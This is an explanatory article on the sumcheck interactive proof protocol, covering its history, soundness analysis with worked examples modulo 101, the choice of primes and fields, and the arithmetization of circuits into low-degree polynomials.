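# Sumcheck protocols for certifying exact counts and output probabilities of circuits

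## What does it take to prove an exact count?

The sumcheck protocol is a method for checking a very large sum without adding it up. A prover with a great deal of computing power announces the total to a verifier that has little computing power, does not trust the prover and could never repeat the calculation. The two exchange some short messages, and the verifier then accepts or rejects the total, with a chance of error that it can make as small as needed. The method grew out of work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan in December 1989. The sum can be an exact count, such as the number of inputs on which a logic circuit outputs 1. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, motivates the method with the practical example of someone who hands data and a computation to an untrusted platform and wants to know that the returned answer is right.

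### Circuits, counts and probabilities

A circuit is a network of logic gates that maps n input bits to one output bit. Its size, S, is its number of gates. Its count is the number of the 2^n possible inputs on which it outputs 1. Its output probability is the chance that it outputs 1 on a random input. If all inputs are equally likely, this probability is the count divided by 2^n, so the exact value of either one determines the other.

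The formula (x1 AND x2) OR x3 is a circuit with three input bits and two gates. It outputs 1 on all four inputs with x3 = 1, and on only one of the four with x3 = 0, where x1 = x2 = 1. The count is therefore 5 out of 8, and the output probability is 5/8.

Many questions about probability are counts in this sense. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, describe a network of n nodes, each of which fails independently with probability 1/2, and ask how likely it is that a path survives from the first node to the last. All 2^n patterns of failure are equally likely, so the answer is the number of patterns that leave a path, divided by 2^n.

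Anyone can check the count for a circuit with three inputs by trying all eight assignments, but with 100 inputs, a machine that tried a billion assignments every second would need about 40 trillion years.

### Why a written proof falls short

One input on which a circuit outputs 1 proves that the circuit's count is above zero. The proof is n bits long, and checking it means running the circuit once. Proving that the count is at least 5 takes five different inputs of this kind.

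Proving an exact count also requires showing that every remaining input gives 0, which a list of inputs that give 1 cannot do. For (x1 AND x2) OR x3, the checker must also check the other three inputs. In general, the obvious proof is the whole table of 2^n rows.

Proving an exact count is difficult even when the count is zero. A computation is considered efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a machine can check efficiently, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. Asking whether any assignment makes a formula true is an NP question, and asking whether the formula is unsatisfiable, a problem called UNSAT, is a coNP question. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026),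 a paper on checking the work of satisfiability solvers, states that short, efficiently checkable certificates of unsatisfiability exist if and only if UNSAT is in NP, which would make NP and coNP equal. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ. Any general scheme of short written proofs for exact counts would also prove unsatisfiability, which is a count of zero, so it would face the same obstacle.

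Sampling can estimate an output probability without a prover, but it does not prove an exact count. Ten thousand random inputs are usually enough to estimate a probability of 5/8 to within about one percentage point. With 2^100 possible inputs, however, no feasible number of samples is enough to distinguish a count of 0 from a count of 1.

### How hard counting is

The complexity class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of counting problems. A function f is in #P if, for some polynomial-time test M, f(x) equals the number of strings y, of a length polynomial in the length of x, for which M(x, y) = 1. The standard example is #SAT, the problem of counting the assignments that make a Boolean formula true.

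Bun (2023) explains in *#P-Completeness, Permanent, Toda's Theorem* that counting for circuits reduces to #SAT with the number unchanged. The reduction gives every gate its own variable. In the running example, let a stand for the AND gate and b for the OR gate, and write the formula "a equals (x1 AND x2), and b equals (a OR x3), and b". Each setting of x1, x2 and x3 forces the values of a and b, so the formula has exactly one satisfying assignment for each input on which the circuit outputs 1, or five in total. #SAT is also #P-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient algorithm for every function in #P.

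Counting solutions can be hard even when deciding whether one exists is easy. Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* tells a fable in which King Arthur wants to marry 150 knights to 150 ladies so that every couple is fond of each other. His magician Merlin sees that this is impossible. Checking all 150! pairings would take far too long, so Merlin points to 79 knights who between them like only 78 ladies, which Arthur can check quickly. A theorem of Dénes Kőnig guarantees that such an obstacle exists whenever there is no perfect matching, meaning a pairing that includes everyone. There is therefore a short proof whether or not a perfect matching exists. Yet Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that computing the exact number of perfect matchings is #P-complete.

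Deciding whether the output probability passes a sharp threshold is no easier than finding the exact count. Bun shows how to turn any method for deciding whether the probability is at least 1/2 into a method for exact counting. The method adds one input bit to a circuit with k inputs and count f. When the new bit is 0, the circuit works as before. When it is 1, the circuit outputs 1 on exactly N of the 2^k inputs, for a chosen N. The new count is f + N out of 2^(k+1), so the probability is at least 1/2 exactly when f + N ≥ 2^k. A binary search finds the smallest such N in roughly k questions, and then f = 2^k − N. In the running example, the smallest N is 3, so the count is 8 − 3 = 5.

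Toda's theorem is the best-known result on the power of exact counting. In 1989, Seinosuke Toda proved that the polynomial hierarchy, PH, is contained in P^#P, meaning that a polynomial-time machine with access to exact counts can solve every problem in the hierarchy. PH contains NP, coNP and all problems defined by a fixed number of nested "there is" and "for all" conditions. One such problem is whether there is a smaller circuit that agrees with a given circuit on all inputs. Arora and Barak write that the theorem was a big surprise because nesting conditions and counting solutions had not seemed comparable. They add that a subexponential algorithm for #SAT would give one for every problem in the hierarchy, while nobody knows how to get that much from a subexponential algorithm for plain satisfiability.

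Arora and Barak note that if P equalled NP, every function in #P would have an efficient approximation, but it is unknown whether the exact values could also be computed efficiently.

### Proofs with questions and coin tosses

The way round the obstacle is to change what a proof is. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, proposed that the checker of a proof might toss coins and ask questions. An interactive proof is an exchange between a prover of unlimited power and a verifier that runs in polynomial time and makes random choices. It must meet two conditions:

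- **Completeness.** If the claim is true, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3.
- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, no prover, whatever its strategy, gets the verifier to accept with probability above 1/3.

The soundness error of a protocol is the largest probability with which any prover can get a false claim accepted. The constants 2/3 and 1/3 are arbitrary, according to MIT's notes, because repeating the protocol and taking the majority result reduces both errors exponentially. Sumcheck has perfect completeness, meaning that an honest prover with a true claim always succeeds. The verifier can therefore reject after a single failed run, and k independent runs reduce a soundness error of ε to ε^k.

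O'Donnell's *A history of the PCP Theorem* describes a small protocol from 1986 that shows why questions help. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the vertices of one gives the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling. If the prover claims that they are not, the verifier tests the claim by secretly picking one of the graphs at random, shuffling its vertex labels and asking the prover which graph the result came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph carries no information about the choice, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. A false claim survives 40 rounds with probability below one in a trillion.

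The soundness error of an interactive proof is the small probability that the verifier's coin tosses lead it to accept a false count. The claim being checked is still one exact integer, whereas a sample's margin of error is uncertainty about the number itself. The soundness error does not depend on any assumption about what the prover can compute.

### The algebra behind the questions

In sumcheck, the verifier sends random numbers and the prover replies with polynomials, and both do all their arithmetic in a finite field. The simplest finite field consists of the integers 0, 1, ..., p − 1 for a prime p, with addition and multiplication modulo p, which means keeping only the remainder on division by p after each operation. Because p is prime, every element except 0 has a multiplicative inverse, so division by any nonzero element is also possible. Modulo 7, for instance, 3 × 5 = 15 leaves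 remainder 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5.

A count computed this way is known only modulo p, so p must be larger than any possible count. Any prime above 2^n will do. For the running example, 11 is large enough. With 7, a claimed count of 1 would look the same as a claimed count of 8.

The method depends on the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots in a field. If r is a root of g, then g(x) = (x − r)h(x) for some polynomial h of degree d − 1. If s is another root, then (s − r)h(s) = 0. In a field, a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. Since s − r is nonzero, s must be a root of h. Factoring out each root therefore lowers the degree by one, and after d roots only a nonzero constant remains. The bound can fail outside a field. Modulo 8, where 2 × 4 = 0, the polynomial x² − 1 has degree 2 but four roots: 1, 3, 5 and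 7.

Two different polynomials f and g of degree at most d agree on at most d points, because f − g is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d whose roots are exactly the points where f and g agree. For example, modulo 11, x² and 3x − 2 agree where x² − 3x + 2 = 0, which is at 1 and 2, and they differ at the other nine points.

This test takes the verifier very little computation. If a prover sends a wrong polynomial, even one with a single wrong coefficient, its value at a random point of the field will differ from the correct polynomial's, except with probability at most d/p. With d = 3 and a prime p near 2^61, that bound is roughly 1 in 10^18.

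### Seven weeks in 1989 and 1990

For some years few people expected much from interactive proofs. O'Donnell writes that Babai had conjectured that even long conversations could prove no more than a single question and answer, and most researchers seem to have regarded the model as a slight randomised extension of NP. Fortnow and Michael Sipser had also given formal evidence for this view. They constructed an oracle, an imaginary box that answers certain questions in one step, and showed that coNP does not have interactive proofs in a world with that box. The proof techniques then in use worked equally well with any oracle, so none of them could show that coNP has interactive proofs without one. Babai called this an "emotional barrier".

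On 27 November 1989 Nisan e-mailed some colleagues a proof that got past it. The proof concerned the permanent of a matrix, which resembles the determinant but has no minus signs. For a matrix of zeros and ones, the permanent is the number of perfect matchings in a graph. Nisan showed that a verifier can check a permanent by questioning several provers who cannot talk to one another. In Chicago, Fortnow wondered whether one prover would be enough, and worked on the question with Karloff and Lund, who was then a student. Fortnow (2009), in *Breaking Walls*, remembers Lund walking into the office to ask why his protocol for the permanent didn't work, when in fact it did. Nisan agreed to merge his now weaker result into theirs, and they e-mailed out the joint paper on 13 December.

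*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) sets out in full the key step, which uses the fact about roots. Suppose the prover has stated the permanents of two n × n matrices A and B, and at least one value is false, but the verifier cannot tell which. The verifier considers the matrices (1 − z)A + zB, which run from A at z = 0 to B at z = 1. Their permanent is a polynomial in z of degree at most n, and the verifier asks for its coefficients. The true polynomial would contradict the false value, so the prover has to send a wrong one. At a random z, the wrong polynomial almost certainly gives a wrong value, which commits the prover to a false permanent for one known matrix. Repeating this step and expanding permanents along their first rows eventually leaves a claim about a 1 × 1 matrix, which the verifier can check directly. For an N × N matrix of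 zeros and ones and a prime p above N!, the soundness error is below N³/p.

Permanents soon proved unnecessary. Babai and Fortnow, and also Adi Shamir, translated Boolean formulas directly into polynomials, so that the same kind of exchange verifies the number of satisfying assignments. Sumcheck certifies counts in this form.

Together with Toda's theorem, the Chicago result put the entire polynomial hierarchy inside IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs. The known upper limit on IP was PSPACE, the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Babai thought a dozen people, perhaps more, were trying to close the gap. Shamir closed it first and announced the result in an e-mail of 26 December with the subject line "IP=PSPACE". Problems in PSPACE can nest any number of "for all" conditions, and each one doubles the degree when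 the problem is translated into polynomials, which soon makes the polynomials too long to send. Shamir kept the degrees small by rewriting the formulas with renamed variables, so that no variable passes through more than two such conditions. On 17 January 1990 Babai, Fortnow and Lund followed with a proof that interactive proofs with several provers capture a still larger class.

The honest prover in the protocol must answer #P-complete questions even when the claim is only that a formula has no satisfying assignment. Lund and colleagues end the journal version of the Chicago paper with an open problem, asking whether a prover that can only decide satisfiability might be enough.

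## How does the sumcheck protocol catch a false count?

The protocol works on a polynomial rather than on the circuit itself. Let g be a polynomial in n variables over the integers modulo a prime p, with degree at most d in each variable, and suppose that g has the same value as the circuit on each of the 2^n inputs of zeros and ones. The sum of g over those inputs is then the count modulo p. Translating the circuit gate by gate produces such a polynomial, and for the running example, (x1 AND x2) OR x3, the result is

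g(x1, x2, x3) = x1x2 + x3 − x1x2x3.

When x3 = 0, g equals x1x2, and when x3 = 1, the two products cancel and leave 1. So g matches the circuit's output on all eight inputs, and its values there add up to 5. Modulo 101, g also has values at points that are not circuit inputs, such as (7, 10, 4), and the verifier asks about points like these.

### One variable per round

The prover begins by announcing a total, C. The exchange then runs as follows.

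1. The prover sends a polynomial g1(X) in one variable, the first round polynomial. It should equal the sum of g(X, x2, ..., xn) over all 0/1 values of x2, ..., xn, with the first variable left open.
2. The verifier checks that g1 has degree at most d and that g1(0) + g1(1) = C.
3. The verifier picks a random field element r1, the first challenge, and sends it to the prover. From now on x1 has the value r1.
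4. Each later round treats the next variable in the same way. The prover sends a round polynomial with that variable open, the earlier variables set to their challenges and the later ones summed over 0 and 1. The verifier checks the degree, checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the value of the previous round polynomial at the previous challenge, and sends a new random challenge.
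5. After round n, the verifier computes g(r1, ..., rn) itself. It accepts if the result equals gn(rn), the value of the last round polynomial at the last challenge.

The check in step 2 works because every input has either x1 = 0 or x1 = 1, so the two halves of the table must add up to the whole. The prover's first claim was about 2^n terms. After the first challenge, the claim is about half as many, and says that the values g(r1, x2, ..., xn) add up to g1(r1). The verifier can compute g1(r1) because it holds the polynomial g1, but it cannot compute the sum of those values, so the prover must defend the claim in the next round. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger, 2024) defines the protocol recursively, with each round turning a claim about a polynomial into a claim about a polynomial with one variable fewer, until only a constant is left.

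The messages are short because a polynomial of degree d has only d + 1 coefficients. The prover sends at most n(d + 1) field elements, and the verifier sends n. With n = 100, d = 3 and 16 bytes per element, the prover sends 6,400 bytes for a sum of 2^100 terms. The verifier's running time is roughly proportional to the length of these messages, plus the time to compute g at one point. The verifier does not need g until that last step, since its messages are only random numbers.

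### An honest run modulo 101

Suppose the prover claims the correct total, 5, and the verifier's challenges turn out to be 7, 10 and 4.

In round 1 the prover replaces x1 with a variable X and adds up g over the four settings of x2 and x3. The setting (0, 0) contributes 0, (0, 1) contributes 1, (1, 0) contributes X and (1, 1) contributes 1, so the round polynomial is X + 2. Its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, as they should. Its value at the challenge 7 is 9, so the prover now has to show that the four values of g(7, x2, x3) add up to 9.

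In round 2, x3 = 0 contributes 7X and x3 = 1 contributes 1, so the prover sends 7X + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 8, which sum to 9. At the challenge 10, it equals 71.

In round 3 no variables remain to be summed, so the prover sends g(7, 10, X) = 70 + X − 70X = 70 − 69X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 70 and 1, which add up to 71. At the challenge 4 it equals 70 − 276 = −206, and adding 3 × 101 gives 97.

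The verifier now does its only independent work, which is to compute g(7, 10, 4) = 70 + 4 − 280 = −206. This is again 97 modulo 101, so the verifier accepts. An honest prover passes whatever the challenges are, because every check compares two ways of writing the same sum.

### A prover that claims 6

Now suppose the prover claims 6. If it sent the correct polynomial, X + 2, the verifier would reject at once because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. The prover needs another polynomial of degree at most 1 whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, and it sends the constant 3.

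The check passes, since 3 + 3 = 6. But at the challenge 7 the constant is 3, while the honest polynomial is 9. The prover is now committed to a new false claim, that the four values g(7, x2, x3) add up to 3. It next sends X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. At the challenge 10 this polynomial gives 11 instead of 71. In the last round the prover sends X + 5, whose values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 6, which add up to 11. At the challenge 4 this gives 9.

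| Round | Challenge | Honest polynomial | Value at challenge | False polynomial | Value at challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | X + 2 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 7X + 1 | 71 | X + 1 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 70 − 69X | 97 | X + 5 | 9 |

All three round checks have passed. The verifier then computes g(7, 10, 4), finds 97 where the prover's last polynomial gives 9, and rejects.

In each round, only one of the 101 equally likely challenges would have let the prover escape detection. In round 1, the prover's constant 3 and the honest polynomial X + 2 agree only at X = 1. If the first challenge had been 1, the prover's remaining claim would have been that the four values g(1, x2, x3) add up to 3. That claim is true, so the prover could have answered honestly from then on, and the verifier would have accepted the false count of 6. The false and honest polynomials agree only at 0 in round 2 and only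 at 37 in round 3, where both equal 42.

### What each rule is for

The round checks only compare the prover's messages with one another, and a prover can always invent consistent messages. The verifier compares them with g only in the final evaluation. MIT's notes illustrate this with f = x1 + x2 modulo 7, whose correct total is 4. The prover states that total and answers the first round honestly. The first challenge is 5, so the honest second polynomial is 5 + X, but the prover sends 4X, which also passes the sum check. The second challenge is 3, where 4X equals 5 modulo 7 but f(5, 3) is 1, so the verifier rejects. The stated total was correct, so a rejection shows that the prover departed from the protocol, but not whether the count is false.

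The order of the messages also matters. If the prover that claims 6 knew in advance that the first challenge would be 7, it could send 32X + 88. Modulo 101, the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 6, and its value at 7 is 9, the same as for the honest polynomial. The prover could then send honest polynomials in the remaining rounds, and the verifier would accept the false count. The verifier must therefore choose each challenge at random, and only after it receives the round polynomial. It doesn't need to keep anything secret after sending the challenge.

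Without the degree check, the protocol would not be sound. By Fermat's little theorem, X^100 equals 1 modulo 101 for every X except 0, so the polynomial 1 − X^100 is 1 at 0 and 0 everywhere else. The prover could add it to the honest X + 2 and send X + 3 − X^100. This polynomial is 3 at both 0 and 1, which gives the false total 6, and it equals the honest polynomial everywhere except 0. The verifier would therefore accept the false claim for 100 of the 101 possible challenges. As Garvía Bosshard and colleagues point out, the proof of soundness relies on the limit on the number of roots, so the verifier has to enforce the degree.

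### Why a false total rarely survives

If C differs from the true sum modulo p, no prover can make the verifier accept with probability above nd/p.

To prove it, let sj be the polynomial an honest prover would send in round j, given the challenges so far, and let gj be the polynomial the actual prover sends. Suppose a false value enters round j, meaning the verifier requires gj(0) + gj(1) to equal some number other than the true sum sj(0) + sj(1). This holds in round 1 by assumption.

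If the prover sends the honest polynomial sj, the sum check fails and the verifier rejects, so the prover has to send some gj different from sj. The difference gj − sj is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, so it has at most d roots. The verifier picks rj at random after receiving gj, so the probability that rj is one of those roots is at most d/p. Otherwise, gj(rj) differs from sj(rj), which is the true sum for round j + 1, so that round also starts with a false value.

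If this continues through all n rounds, the prover ends with a false value for sn(rn) = g(r1, ..., rn). The verifier computes g(r1, ..., rn) itself, so it rejects. A cheating prover can therefore succeed only if at least one of the n challenges is lucky. Each challenge is lucky with probability at most d/p, so the prover succeeds with probability at most the sum of these bounds, nd/p.

In the running example n = 3, d = 1 and p = 101, so the bound is 3/101, or about 2.97%. A prover with unlimited computing power can work out which challenges would let a false count pass, but it cannot influence which challenges the verifier draws.

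Adding up the error probabilities of the rounds gives nd/p, which slightly overestimates the chance that a false count is accepted. Levrat, Medevielle and Nardi (2025) derive the sharper bound 1 − (1 − d/p)^n in *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol*. A false value leads to another false value in the next round with probability at least 1 − d/p, so the value is still false at the end with probability at least (1 − d/p)^n. For the example, the sharper bound is 2.94%. A prover can achieve this figure if, in every round, it picks a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at one challenge, and sends only true polynomials once such a challenge is drawn. It then gets through on 30,301 of the 1,030,301 possible triples of challenges. For large fields the two bounds are practically equal, and nd/p is easier to work with.

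Although the argument is short, it is worth checking by machine. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues list published proof systems with faulty analyses, including one that understated the probability that cheating succeeds. They proved the completeness and soundness of sumcheck in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. Their main theorem uses the total degree of g, the largest sum of exponents in any term. In the running example that is 3, because of the term x1x2x3, so their bound would be 9/101. They note that the largest degree in a single variable also works and gives a tighter bound.

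*Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) takes its per-round foundation from the Isabelle proof. It also describes a library for the proof checker Lean with a full soundness proof of the GKR protocol, which runs sumcheck once for each layer of a circuit.

### Making the error smaller

An error probability of 3% is far too high for most purposes, especially if the prover may try again after a rejection. A cheating prover that is accepted 2.94% of the time needs 34 attempts on average to succeed, and has a 95% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts.

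Repeating the protocol with fresh challenges lowers the error. Two runs modulo 101 bring the bound down to 9/10,201, or about 1 in 1,100. One run with a larger prime lowers it further for the same amount of communication. An element takes 7 bits modulo 101 and 14 bits modulo 10,007, so one run modulo 10,007 requires as much communication as two runs modulo 101, but its bound is 3/10,007, or about 1 in 3,300. In general, doubling the length of the field elements lowers the bound from nd/p to roughly nd/p², whereas a second run lowers it to (nd)²/p², which is larger by a factor of nd.

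Arithmetic modulo a large prime takes so little computation that repeating the protocol is seldom worthwhile. For a circuit with 20 inputs and a polynomial of degree 3 in each variable, a prime just above 2^20 gives a bound of about 1 in 17,000 on the chance of accepting a false count. The prime 2^61 − 1 lowers the bound to about 1 in 4 × 10^16, and field elements still fit into a 64-bit machine word.

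The verifier also has to turn random bits from its coin tosses into random elements modulo p. In Lund and colleagues' protocol, it draws a number below the next power of two and tries again if the number is p or more. For p = 101, it draws seven bits, which give a number from 0 to 127, and discards the 27 values above 100. If a fixed number of draws all fail, which is rare, the verifier accepts. This keeps the completeness perfect and adds a tiny amount to the soundness error.

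Another approach is to cut the number of rounds, since each round gives the prover another chance to escape detection. Levrat and colleagues do this by splitting the variables into two halves instead of removing one at a time. This produces two smaller sums, which the verifier combines into one using a random coefficient. With 1,024 variables, the number of rounds falls from 1,024 to about ten. The soundness error is then at most (log2 n + 1)(D + 1)/p, where D is the total degree of g, which is an improvement only if D is not too large.

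The drawback is that the prover's messages become polynomials in many variables, which are too long to send. In practice the prover sends a cryptographic commitment to each polynomial, a short string that binds the prover to that polynomial and lets the prover later prove its values. Soundness then depends on the prover being unable to break the commitment, an assumption the original protocol does not need.

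### From a remainder to the exact count

A successful run establishes the total only modulo p, so p must exceed 2^n for the total to be the exact count. For long inputs, a prime this large also makes the soundness error small. A circuit with 100 inputs needs a prime above 2^100, and with d = 3 the soundness error is then below 300/2^100, or about 1 in 4 × 10^27. For short inputs, a prime just above 2^n can leave the soundness error large. In the running example, a prime of 11 would be enough for the exact count, but the error bound nd/p would then be 3/11.

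In the protocol of Lund and colleagues for the permanent of an N × N matrix, the prover picks a prime between N! and 2 · N! and attaches a short proof that it is prime. The verifier must insist on this proof because the limit on roots can fail for a composite modulus. The prime must also be large. A cheating prover that could choose a small prime would choose one that divides the difference between the true count and the false one, and the false claim would then be true modulo that prime.

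Several smaller primes can replace the single large one. By the Chinese remainder theorem, a number's remainders modulo different primes determine the number modulo the product of those primes, so they determine the count if the product exceeds 2^n. In the running example, the count leaves remainder 2 modulo 3 and remainder 0 modulo 5, and 5 is the only number from 0 to 8 with those remainders. For a circuit with 100 inputs, two primes near 2^61 are enough, since their product is near 2^122, and all the arithmetic stays within machine words.

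The prover and verifier then run sumcheck once for each prime. A false count can be correct modulo all the primes but one. The claim 8, for example, leaves the correct remainder 2 modulo 3, so only the run modulo 5 can expose it. The theorem guarantees that a false count between 0 and 2^n is wrong modulo at least one of the primes, because otherwise its difference from the true count would be divisible by their product. The overall soundness error is therefore the largest of the individual errors, not their product as it would be if the runs were repetitions of the same check. With 100 inputs, d = 3 and two primes near 2^61, the error is about 1 in 8 × 10^15.

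The primes can be very small if exactness is the only concern. *A Tight Lower Bound for Counting Hamiltonian Cycles via Matrix Rank* (2017) uses the theorem to recover the number of satisfying assignments from remainders modulo primes roughly as large as n. Primes that small suit an algorithm that computes the remainders itself. In sumcheck modulo such a prime, however, the bound nd/p on the probability of missing a false count would be around d, and a probability bound of 1 or more is useless. *How proofs are prepared at Camelot* (2016), which deals with written proofs for counting problems, uses several primes of intermediate size, about 2^(n/2).

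### Fields in which the count disappears

For every prime p and positive integer k, there is a finite field with p^k elements. The number p is the field's characteristic, which means that a sum of p ones equals 0. The integers modulo p are the case k = 1, where the field's size and characteristic are equal. The soundness bound depends on the size, so for general k it is nd/p^k instead of nd/p. But the total gives the count only modulo p, however large k is, because increasing k doesn't change the characteristic.

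The extreme case is characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. These fields are attractive in practice because addition is the exclusive-or of two bit strings. In a field with 2^128 elements, the soundness error for the running example is at most 3/2^128. But the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1, and the counts 1, 3, 5 and 7 all lead to the same claim, so the verifier becomes almost certain that the count is odd but learns nothing else about it.

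The parity of a count gives much less information than the count itself. *New Algorithms for Parity-SAT and Its Bounded-Occurrence Versions* (2026) studies how to decide whether a formula has an odd number of satisfying assignments, and gives algorithms with better bounds than those known for exact counting. A simple shortcut explains some of the advantage. A variable that appears nowhere in the formula doubles the number of satisfying assignments, so an algorithm can answer "even" without further work.

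*Counting Homomorphisms to Square-Free Graphs, Modulo 2* (2015) describes a more extreme case, a problem in which flipping every variable in a solution always gives another solution. The solutions come in pairs, so their number is always even. But finding the exact number is #P-complete, and even deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete.

A total of 0 in characteristic 2 is therefore no evidence that a formula is unsatisfiable. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) avoids this problem, in a proof that requires a field of fixed characteristic, by replacing the count with a generating polynomial of degree at most n. In every characteristic, this polynomial is identically zero exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. The verifier picks a random point and uses sumcheck to test whether the polynomial is zero there. If the formula is satisfiable, the value at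 that point is zero with probability at most n divided by the number of field elements from which the verifier draws each coordinate. The method can certify a count of zero in any characteristic, but it does not recover any other count.

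## How is a circuit turned into a polynomial?

Sumcheck needs a polynomial that agrees with the circuit on every input of zeros and ones. Arithmetization, the step that produces one, replaces each logic gate with a piece of arithmetic:

| Gate | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| NOT a | 1 − a |
| a AND b | ab |
| a OR b | a + b − ab |

Without the last term of the OR rule, an OR gate with two true inputs would output 2, and the sum would count that input to the circuit twice.

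For the running example, (x1 AND x2) OR x3, these rules give the polynomial x1x2 + x3 − x1x2x3 used above. The verifier can evaluate a circuit's polynomial at any point by applying the rules to the numbers gate by gate, without multiplying the polynomial out. This takes about as many steps as running the circuit once.

The polynomial must also have a low degree, because the prover sends d + 1 coefficients for a variable of degree d. The gate rules alone keep the degree low for some circuits but let it grow very large for others.

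### Formulas keep the degree low

In a formula, the output of each gate feeds at most one other gate, so the circuit is a tree. Input variables enter at the leaves, and the same variable may enter at several leaves. The polynomial's degree in a variable is at most the number of leaves where that variable enters. A single leaf has degree 1, and a NOT gate does not change the degree. An AND or OR gate multiplies the polynomials of its two branches, so their degrees add. Their leaf counts also add, because the branches share no leaves.

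A formula with S gates has at most S + 1 leaves, so the degrees of its polynomial in the individual variables sum to at most S + 1. The running example has two gates, three leaves and degree 1 in each of three variables. For any formula, the prover sends at most n + S + 1 field elements. Summing the error over the rounds, as for the bound nd/p, gives a soundness error of at most (S + 1)/p.

### Reused gates make the degree explode

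A general circuit can feed one gate's output into several others, which often makes it far smaller than any equivalent formula. The two branches below a gate can then contain the same leaves, so the degree in a variable can double at every gate on the way to the output. The degree can reach 2^D, where D is the circuit's depth (the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output).

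This happens in a circuit for parity, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The parity of two bits can be computed as (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), which takes four gates and uses each bit twice. Its polynomial is (a + b − ab)(1 − ab), which has degree 2 in a. If 99 of these blocks form a chain that takes in 100 bits one at a time, the circuit has only 396 gates. But x1 passes through all 99 blocks, and each block doubles the degree in x1, so the final degree is 2^99. The verifier could still evaluate the polynomial at one point in about 400 steps, but the round polynomial for x1 would have more than 6 × 10^29 coefficients. The soundness bound would also be useless unless p were far larger than 2^99.

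The degree depends on how the circuit is built as well as on the function. A balanced tree of the same blocks computes the parity of 128 bits in seven levels, and its degree in each variable is only 128. If parity of two bits is treated as a single gate, with the rule a + b − 2ab, even the long chain has degree 1 in each variable, but most circuits can't be simplified this way.

### The polynomial of lowest degree is too hard to evaluate

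Every function f on 0/1 inputs has a multilinear extension, a polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable that agrees with f on all those inputs. To build it, take each input w on which f is 1 and form a product with the factor xj wherever wj = 1 and the factor 1 − xj wherever wj = 0. This product is 1 at w and 0 at every other 0/1 input, so the sum of these products agrees with f. The extension is unique because the difference of any two would have degree at most 1 in each variable and be zero on all 0/1 inputs, and only the zero polynomial has both properties.

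With the multilinear extension, the prover would send two field elements per round for any circuit. But the verifier would have to evaluate the extension at a random point in its final check, which is as hard as counting. At the point (1/2, ..., 1/2), each of the products equals 1/2^n, so the extension's value is the count divided by 2^n, which is the output probability. The polynomial of the running example is already multilinear, and its value there is 1/4 + 1/2 − 1/8 = 5/8. Modulo 101, 1/2 is 51, because 2 × 51 leaves remainder 1. The polynomial's value at (51, 51, 51) is 89, and 8 × 89 = 712 leaves remainder 5, which is the count.

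Evaluating the extension at random points is no easier than evaluating it at (1/2, ..., 1/2). On a line through (1/2, ..., 1/2) in a random direction, the extension is a polynomial of degree at most n in one variable, so its values at n + 1 other points on the line determine its value at (1/2, ..., 1/2), which gives the count. Each of those points on its own is uniformly random. A verifier that could evaluate the extension at random points could therefore compute the count without a prover.

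The gate rules give a polynomial that is easy to evaluate but may have a very high degree, while the multilinear extension has the lowest possible degree but is too hard to evaluate. Three well-known methods address this problem. One adds variables, another adds rounds that lower the degree, and the third, the GKR protocol, makes the prover justify the value of the multilinear extension layer by layer.

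### A variable for every gate

The reduction from circuits to #SAT described earlier is the Tseitin encoding, which Grigori Tseitin introduced in the 1960s. It assigns a variable to every gate. In the running example, a stands for the AND gate and b for the OR gate.

To turn "w equals v" into arithmetic, use the factor wv + (1 − w)(1 − v). For zeros and ones, this is 1 if w and v are equal and 0 if they differ. With v = a + x3 − ax3 for the OR gate, the polynomial for the example is

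b · [a·x1x2 + (1 − a)(1 − x1x2)] · [bv + (1 − b)(1 − v)].

The inputs determine the value of every gate, so for each setting of x1, x2 and x3, both brackets equal 1 at only one setting of a and b. At that setting the polynomial equals b, the circuit's output, so the sum over all 32 settings of the five variables is still 5.

The degrees in all variables now add up to at most 3S + 1, however often the circuit reuses a gate. Each of the S gates contributes one bracket, which has degree 1 in the gate's own variable and in at most two others, and the output variable appears once more at the front. Sumcheck takes n + S rounds, the prover sends at most n + 4S + 1 field elements, and the soundness error is at most (3S + 1)/p. In the final check, the verifier evaluates each bracket once. The running example requires five rounds and 12 field elements, compared with three rounds and six elements for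 the direct translation.

Satisfiability solvers use a version of the encoding that consists only of clauses, which are ORs of variables and negated variables. For an AND gate, the clauses are (NOT a OR x1), (NOT a OR x2) and (a OR NOT x1 OR NOT x2). Translating them directly into a polynomial gives the same count, but variables appear seven times in these clauses, so the degrees add up to 7 per gate instead of 3.

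Gates that feed only one other gate don't need a variable, because the part of the circuit between two reused gates is a formula. In the parity chain with 100 inputs, adding a variable for the output of each block except the last is enough. The protocol then takes 198 rounds, and the prover sends 692 field elements in total.

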